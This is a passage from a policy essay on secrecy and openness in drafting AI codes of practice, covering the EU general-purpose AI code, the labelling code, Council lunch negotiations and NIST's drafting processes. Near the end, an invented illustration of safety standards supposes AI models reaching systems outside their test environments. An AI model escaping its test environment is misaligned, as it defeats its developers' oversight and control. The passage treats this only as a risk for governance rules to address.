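The Commission had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the AI Office. In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman about what they considered conflicts of interest. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and had received a partner award from Microsoft in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two complainants said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns.

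The campaigners' sources said that the consultants organised meetings, handled communications, and reviewed or summarised written comments. The consultants did not write the code. The summaries matter most, since a chair facing 354 submissions may rely on them to decide which to read closely. There is no public evidence that the consultants slanted any summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

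This complaint has not led to any finding against the Commission. When the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, presented her annual report in April 2026, The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of them about the consultants. Her office may have rejected or closed the complaint by then.

One of the three inquiries did concern the code's content. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information about the energy their models consume, including during development, but the code appears to exempt them in some circumstances. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) identifies the complainant as Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament. He had asked the Commission to correct the code. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks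 Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission answered that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate.

Anjinho opened her inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*) and asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts. In October, the European Ombudsman announced in *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) that she had closed the inquiry with an encouragement to the Commission.

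The Commission's answer has a practical justification, since companies might withdraw and other participants would ask for changes too if it could rewrite one clause after adoption. But the answer means that a mistake in a single clause can remain after approval as long as the rest of the code is good enough. Lagodinsky, a member of the legislature that passed the Act, had no more power to correct the code than an ordinary complainant.

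### Who signed

The day after publication, the largest companies were still undecided. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that Meta and Google wanted to study the text and that OpenAI was examining it. Their indecision is a little surprising if American companies had already had exclusive access to a late version. Only some of them may have seen it, or they may have been putting off a decision while the Commission and the member states assessed the code.

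Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Amazon signed the whole code. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* also names Amazon as a signatory. Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign. xAI criticised the copyright rules and signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its copyright and transparency duties.

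xAI's choice has a consequence for packaged compromises. If the drafters had softened the safety chapter in return for stricter copyright rules, a company could have taken the first and declined the second. Letting companies sign chapter by chapter wins more signatures, but it limits trades to clauses within the same chapter.

The provider workshops may have helped to win over Google, which had cast doubt on its participation and obtained some of the changes it wanted. But Meta was also invited to the workshops and refused to sign the code. It announced this in February, before the third draft, and the concessions in that draft did not change its mind. Nearly all the large developers had the same access, so there is no comparable group without it to show how many would have signed anyway.

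Companies also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to the workshops. UGGC Avocats notes that the Commission had announced stricter controls for companies that stayed out. If complying through the code costs a provider €10 million and proving compliance another way costs €14 million, the provider should accept up to €4 million worth of requirements that go beyond the Act. The drafters could have used this margin to ask for more, and each provider had a reason to understate its own margin.

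Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission weakened its position by treating signatures from large technology companies as the measure of success. They point out that the Commission could have given the code general validity without those companies. They also think some companies saw refusing to sign as a way to show support for the US government. If that was why Meta refused, neither a different text nor more workshops would have persuaded it to sign.

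### The code on AI-generated content

In November 2025, the Commission began work on a second code, on the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. Article 50 of the Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that computers can recognise it as AI-generated. Organisations that use such systems, called deployers, must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

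The process was smaller and faster. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code*, six independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 180 stakeholders. The first code had more than five times as many participants. *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (Fishley, 2026) dates the first draft to 17 December 2025 and describes plans for one more draft in about March. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026, roughly seven months after the process started. Companies then had less than eight weeks before the obligations began to apply on 2 August.

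This text also became less strict during drafting. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* compares the first draft with the final version. The first draft required several layers of marking in every case, such as a hidden watermark and a note in the file's metadata. The final code accepts a single layer for plain text that cannot carry metadata and for systems in closed, physically controlled environments. Three other measures became optional: information about where content came from, a function for adding visible marks, and forensic tools that try to detect AI-generated content. The forensic tools are optional because, according to the code, they are not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

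Outside experts can test that reason by trying the tools. The change also suggests some caution about the first code, because drafters can make a mandatory provision optional when they learn that nobody can comply with it yet. That explanation is less convincing for discrimination, since researchers could already measure some kinds of bias in models.

This code formally allows companies to sign only part of it. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) describes separate sections for providers and deployers, who can sign either one. Companies that returned the form by 22 July would appear on the initial list of signatories, and others could join later. The advertising group Dentsu announced in August that it had signed, calling itself the first global marketing and advertising group to do so. Its signature was probably easier to win than that of a developer that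 would have to change how its models work, because an advertising group mainly has to label what it publishes and may gain clients' trust by promising to.

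## Combining closed and open stages

Opening every meeting may not end secrecy, mainly because participants can move their bargaining to places that nobody can watch.

### Lunches at the Council of the European Union

Ministers in the Council of the EU used to negotiate laws almost entirely in secret. The Council made public access to its documents the rule in 2001, and since 2009 it has streamed its debates on legislation live. *Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine, 2024) examined whether ministers responded by discussing more of their business over meals.

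Working lunches suit bargaining because each country usually sends only its minister, and nobody takes minutes or circulates papers. Kleine used meal breaks as a measure of informal negotiation and compared how common they were as the Council became more open. According to an early draft of the study, Kleine counted the breaks by searching the agendas, minutes and press releases of Council meetings for "lunch", "breakfast" and "dinner". Between 1990 and 2018, the Council held 2,270 meetings and recorded 790 breaks that included most of its members, or about 35 for every 100 meetings. Breaks ranged from none to 27 per half-year, while meetings stayed fairly steady at about 39. The share of meetings with a break rose around 1995, 2000 and 2005, and fell around 2013.

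The published study, which extends to 2019, reports a substantial increase in breaks. Their use correlated with reforms that made the Council more transparent and with concern about political opposition at home, notably Euroscepticism. The counts do not show how many of the additional breaks any one reform caused.

Other changes could explain part of the rise. New countries joined the EU in 1995 and 2004, so ministers may have wanted a smaller room as much as a more private one. One observer compared the enlarged Council to Brussels' central station at rush hour. The records also include only the meals that officials thought worth reporting. Officials may have reported fewer lunches when the whole meeting was secret, because it mattered less where a discussion took place, although they told Kleine that their reporting had not changed. Ministers were also doing business over lunch before most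 of the reforms. European Voice (1997) reported that the Dutch presidency planned to limit foreign ministers' lunches to 90 minutes and keep them to minor matters, so that ministers would do the real work at the Council table.

Kleine's draft describes how a lunch break can move negotiations out of public view. In 2013, agriculture ministers were debating a reform of farm subsidies in a broadcast session when the country chairing the meeting called a lunch break. It then reopened the public session and announced a compromise, without saying which governments had made concessions.

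Kleine and Huntington (2024), in *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement*, argue that private discussions over lunch make agreement easier. Officials interviewed for the study thought so too, but the privacy suits them. Publicity can also help. According to LSE's *The trade-off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision-making*, the country chairing the Council can sometimes use public scrutiny to make governments drop self-serving arguments.

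KAN's *Informal discussion on the sidelines of meetings* notes that members of standards committees also often negotiate compromises in breaks and over dinner. The drafters of an AI code would probably do the same if every formal session were public. A scheduled closed session may therefore be better for outsiders than an open one where everybody avoids bargaining, because outsiders at least know when the bargaining took place and who was there.

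### Consulting first and bargaining later

Drafters can ask the public what a text should cover, then negotiate it in private. This lets outsiders raise subjects that the first draft might otherwise omit, and negotiators can still trade one clause for another. But outsiders cannot respond to those trades, a complaint critics made about the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

The EU makes many of its laws through a more structured version of this design. In private talks called trilogues, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council negotiate from positions they have already adopted. EESC's *Investigation of informal trilogue negotiations since the Lisbon Treaty* describes trilogues as the standard way to reach agreement and finds that the negotiating teams have become more accountable to their institutions, though they could still improve. ClientEarth's *Briefing on transparency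 in trilogues* explains that the negotiators' working document sets out each institution's position next to any provisional compromise. A reader who obtains this document can see which institution gave way on a clause, but not necessarily what it received in return.

Readers also need to see the text while it can still be changed. Transparency International EU's *Time for a slow politics movement* recounts how negotiators announced a deal on money-laundering rules shortly before Christmas and presented it as a major blow against corruption. The final text appeared later with a written statement in which the Austrian government pointed out loopholes, but even Austria recognised that it was too late to reopen the deal. An early consultation on an AI code would not prevent this problem unless the drafters also published the negotiated text before anyone signed it.

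### A neutral chair with a single text

In the single-text procedure, a mediator writes a draft and asks each party separately what is wrong with it. The mediator revises the draft and repeats the process until no further improvement seems possible. The parties then accept or reject the whole text. American mediators used this method at Camp David in 1978 and went through about 23 drafts in 13 days before Egypt and Israel agreed.

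Suppose that under a draft AI code, companies would report serious incidents to a government office within 72 hours. One company tells the chair that it could do this only if the office kept the reports confidential for six months. Another says that it needs a week to investigate. Under the next draft, companies would send a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within a week, and the office would promise six months of confidentiality. Neither company has had to concede anything in front of the other or commit before seeing all the terms.

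The procedure gives the chair a lot of power. It also lets parties exaggerate their difficulties when no rival or independent tester is there to contradict them, so the chair needs technical staff who can check their claims. The chairs of the EU code used a similar procedure, with one text and separate workshops for providers, and other participants resented the providers' access. Chairs can reduce that resentment by offering other groups equal time.

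Camp David is weak evidence that the method works in general, because people remember it for its success. The United Nations conference on the law of the sea also adopted a single negotiating text in 1975. Negotiators finished the treaty in 1982, but the United States refused to sign it because of its rules on seabed mining. A company that would prefer to have no code can also refuse to sign one, however skilfully the chair drafts it.

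### Outsiders in the closed room

Organisers can also admit a few independent testers or campaigners to the private talks. This gives absent groups some protection from deals made at their expense. The closest evidence comes from the World Trade Organization, where the presence of third parties made settlements less likely but seems to have spread the benefits more widely.

Companies may speak less freely in front of a critic. A critic who has promised confidentiality cannot ask the people she represents whether a compromise is acceptable. Her presence may also help the organisers call the process inclusive, as happened with the EU code. She would have more influence if she could publish a dissent before adoption. Austria's statement on the money-laundering rules was such a dissent, but it came too late to change anything.

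### Minutes without names and records released later

Unattributed minutes let outsiders see which arguments the drafters heard without revealing who made them. However, outsiders can't hold individuals accountable for what they said, and the minutes are useful only if they record the arguments. The Good Lobby's *Meeting minutes charade* criticises the published minutes of EU officials' meetings with lobbyists. Some contain only a bland reference to "current affairs" or a single 25-word paragraph, while more detailed minutes remain confidential. Minutes of a drafting session would be more useful if they had to list each proposal, the objections to it and the options the drafters rejected.

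Delayed release protects participants from immediate publicity and lets outsiders hold them to account later. But a delay does not restore the candour of a private meeting. The Federal Reserve waits five years to publish its transcripts, yet its newer members asked fewer questions once they knew about the policy. Five years is also a long time in AI, so drafters could publish the arguments after one year and the speakers' names after five, though a company worried about lawsuits might still object to both.

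An independent inspector can examine records without waiting for their release. During the inquiry described in *Transparency of legislative work within Council preparatory bodies*, the European Ombudsman arranged to inspect the Council's files on legislation completed in 2016. An inspector of an AI code could compare the confidential minutes with the published ones and report whether the published version was fair.

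### How NIST drafted its risk framework

Publishing drafts with reasons for accepting or rejecting comments gives outsiders a chance to correct the text. In experiments, people accepted decisions made in private more readily when the decision-makers justified them carefully. But readers of a published draft may see one part of a compromise before the rest is ready.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used several rounds of public drafts and workshops to write its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the harm that AI might cause. Congress had told it to produce one. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) gives the timeline:

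- **July 2021:** NIST asked the public for information.
- **October 2021:** it held a workshop, having first published a summary of the responses.
- **December 2021:** it published a concept paper for comment.
- **March 2022:** it published a first draft and held a second workshop.
- **August to October 2022:** it took comments on a second draft and held a third workshop.
- **January 2023:** it released the framework, 18 months after the first request.

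NIST's director said at the launch that the agency had heard from more than 240 organisations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*. NIST reported that more than 800 people joined the first day of one workshop. It also posted written comments on its website with their authors' names, including *AI RMF 2nd Draft comments* (2022) from the technology consultancy Avanade, so anyone could compare what an organisation had asked for with what the next draft contained.

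NIST's process is good evidence that an agency can gather views openly and still finish a text in reasonable time. It is weaker evidence about bargaining, because NIST wrote the framework itself and needed no company's signature, so no company could block a clause by threatening to leave. The framework also lets organisations decide how much risk they will tolerate, so NIST avoided the disputes that a code with firm limits would cause.

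### The zero drafts pilot

In March 2025, NIST announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", thorough first versions of standards that it prepares with public input. People had told NIST that AI standards were needed quickly, and that the work should involve many kinds of experts who do not usually take part in it. The project is meant to address both demands, which are hard to satisfy together. According to its project page, NIST chooses a topic after asking for suggestions, publishes a concept paper or outline, writes a draft, revises it after further comments, and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a formal standard.

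NIST offered four topics and chose two: public documentation of AI datasets and models, and the testing of AI systems. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists NIST's sources of input as email, listening sessions that other organisations host, NIST's AI consortium and a working group that coordinates AI standards. Written submissions go on the public record. NIST also asks commenters to disclose whether they used an AI assistant to write their comments, which is sensible because anyone can now produce a long submission in minutes.

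In its draft on documentation, the *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST proposed to cover datasets and models and explained why it would leave out complete AI systems, which may combine a model with filters and other software. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the digital rights group asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting systems. BSA (2025), a software industry association, wanted different levels of disclosure and better protection for proprietary information.

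The draft that followed, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), still left systems out. Amironesei and Dunietz explained that documentation practices for systems were less mature, and that they had found no principled way to include some components without including them all. They invited reviewers to suggest one. A critic can answer that reasoning, for example by showing that companies already document their filters well. The draft also lists protecting proprietary information among the outcomes organisations should weigh, though not necessarily because of BSA's comment. Not every commenter can learn from a general explanation what happened to each request.

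NIST released this draft in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), it was the first document from the pilot, and the comment period ended on 16 September. NIST plans to revise the text and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standardisation. If INCITS/AI proposes the text and the international committee accepts it, the usual consensus procedure begins, with NIST as one of many participants. The draft on testing was further behind. NIST's *Outline* (2025) was open for comment until 12 September 2025, and the project page still had only an outline at the end of July 2026.

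The pilot took 16 months to produce its first draft, nearly as long as the entire risk framework took, and the formal procedure has not started. It is too early to say whether zero drafts save time, but they may still help outsiders, who can compare the finished standard with a public zero draft and ask why a provision disappeared.

### An illustration: the standards due in January 2027

The six signatories of the 2026 White House accord are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House's wording, as reported by CNA, leaves open whether they will share one set of standards or each write their own. The following illustration assumes a shared set. Its procedure, the dates before the deadline and the companies' positions are invented.

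The White House set the deadline on 3 December 2026, which left 59 days. A neutral chair could have divided them like this:

| Stage | What needs confidentiality | What the chair could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda, 4–8 December | Details of incidents that companies describe to the chair | Topics, participants and timetable |
| First text, 9–15 December | Companies' test logs and present controls | A complete draft, with reasons, on 16 December |
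| Comments, 16 December–8 January | Trade secrets and dangerous detail in submissions | All other comments, with their authors' names |
| Bargaining, 9–22 January | Each company's offers and limits | Dates, attendance and unattributed minutes |
| Adoption, 23–31 January | Only detail that would help attackers | A revised text with answers to comments on 23 January, then any dissents and the final standards |
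| Revision, from February | New incident reports, until companies have fixed the fault | A fixed revision date and summaries of compliance |

One of the accord's aims is to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". At the agenda stage, the companies would tell the chair separately how their models had reached systems outside a test environment. The chair might learn that alarms usually sounded, but staff sometimes took days to check them. She could publish this finding without naming a company or describing how a model got out.

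Her first draft therefore requires a person to review every such alarm within 24 hours. Independent testers point out that a company could comply by glancing at the alarm and closing it, so she also requires the company to pause the test until someone finds the cause, and to record that cause. The testers can spot this gap without seeing any company's logs.

During the private bargaining, five companies accept the 24-hour limit. The sixth says it needs 72 hours because it has no qualified staff at weekends. To get the sixth signature without raising the limit for everyone, the chair lets a company take 72 hours until 30 April, provided that it runs no high-risk tests at weekends before then. The published reason is that some developers need time to hire staff. Outsiders do not know which company asked for the exception, but they can see what it is for and when it ends.

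The last week allows time to correct mistakes in the revised text but not to renegotiate it. A dissent published on 25 January, rather than with the signatures, could still persuade a board to ask for a change.

The short deadline rules out a second full comment round, the procedure of a formal standards body, and thresholds that depend on new experiments. The single comment round runs over Christmas and New Year, as did the one for the second draft of the EU code. An auditor hired on the last permitted day, 31 December, would have about a week to comment. The chair could partly make up for this by calling the January text provisional, holding a longer comment round from February to April, and requiring a revision by the end of June. A company that disliked the provisional text could try to delay the revision, so the text should say what happens if no revision is made by then. For example,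 the exception for weekend staff should expire anyway.

### Detecting a decision made in private

A mixed design gives organisers an easy way to claim openness. They can agree on the important terms with a few companies, then hold a consultation, publish a draft and thank hundreds of participants. The public stages may make the result harder to criticise, because the organisers can say everyone had a chance to speak.

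Comparing the last public draft with the final version is a first step toward finding changes made at a company's private request. Suppose a code changes in 40 places between the two, and 30 of the changes match published comments. The drafters should explain the other ten, which may be their own corrections or responses to private requests. The 30 matching changes may also include private requests, since drafters can grant a company's request and cite a similar public comment as the reason.

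To distinguish these possibilities, outsiders would need to see:

- a calendar of every meeting about the text, including meetings with a single company, and who attended;
- every version that left the drafters' hands, with the dates and the recipients;
- each written comment, with the drafters' answer and the reason for it;
- a reason for each substantial change that no public comment requested;
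- a report from an independent inspector who has compared these records with the confidential files.

The dates in the first two items matter most. If a company received a new version on Monday and met the drafters on Wednesday, and a clause it opposed disappeared on Friday, outsiders would know to ask about that deletion, though the sequence would not prove that the company caused it.

Organisers could publish the calendar of meetings without revealing what anyone said. In 2015, the Dutch mission to the EU became the first to disclose whom its two most senior diplomats were meeting during its presidency of the Council, according to Transparency International EU's *A glimmer of light in the EU Council's black box*. Other countries' missions declined to do so during the presidencies that followed, though some later began to publish their meetings under pressure from campaigners. Voluntary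 disclosure is easy to abandon, so organisers should commit to it before drafting begins.

Chatham House has called for a public report on the drafting of the EU code, covering which meetings should be open or closed and how to deal with corporate lobbying. It would help future drafters, but the people who ran the process would help to write it. An inspector with access to the minutes, emails and earlier versions could check their account. Kleine could count the Council's lunches only because officials had recorded them, and an inspector would likewise miss an unrecorded phone call or dinner unless a participant disclosed it.
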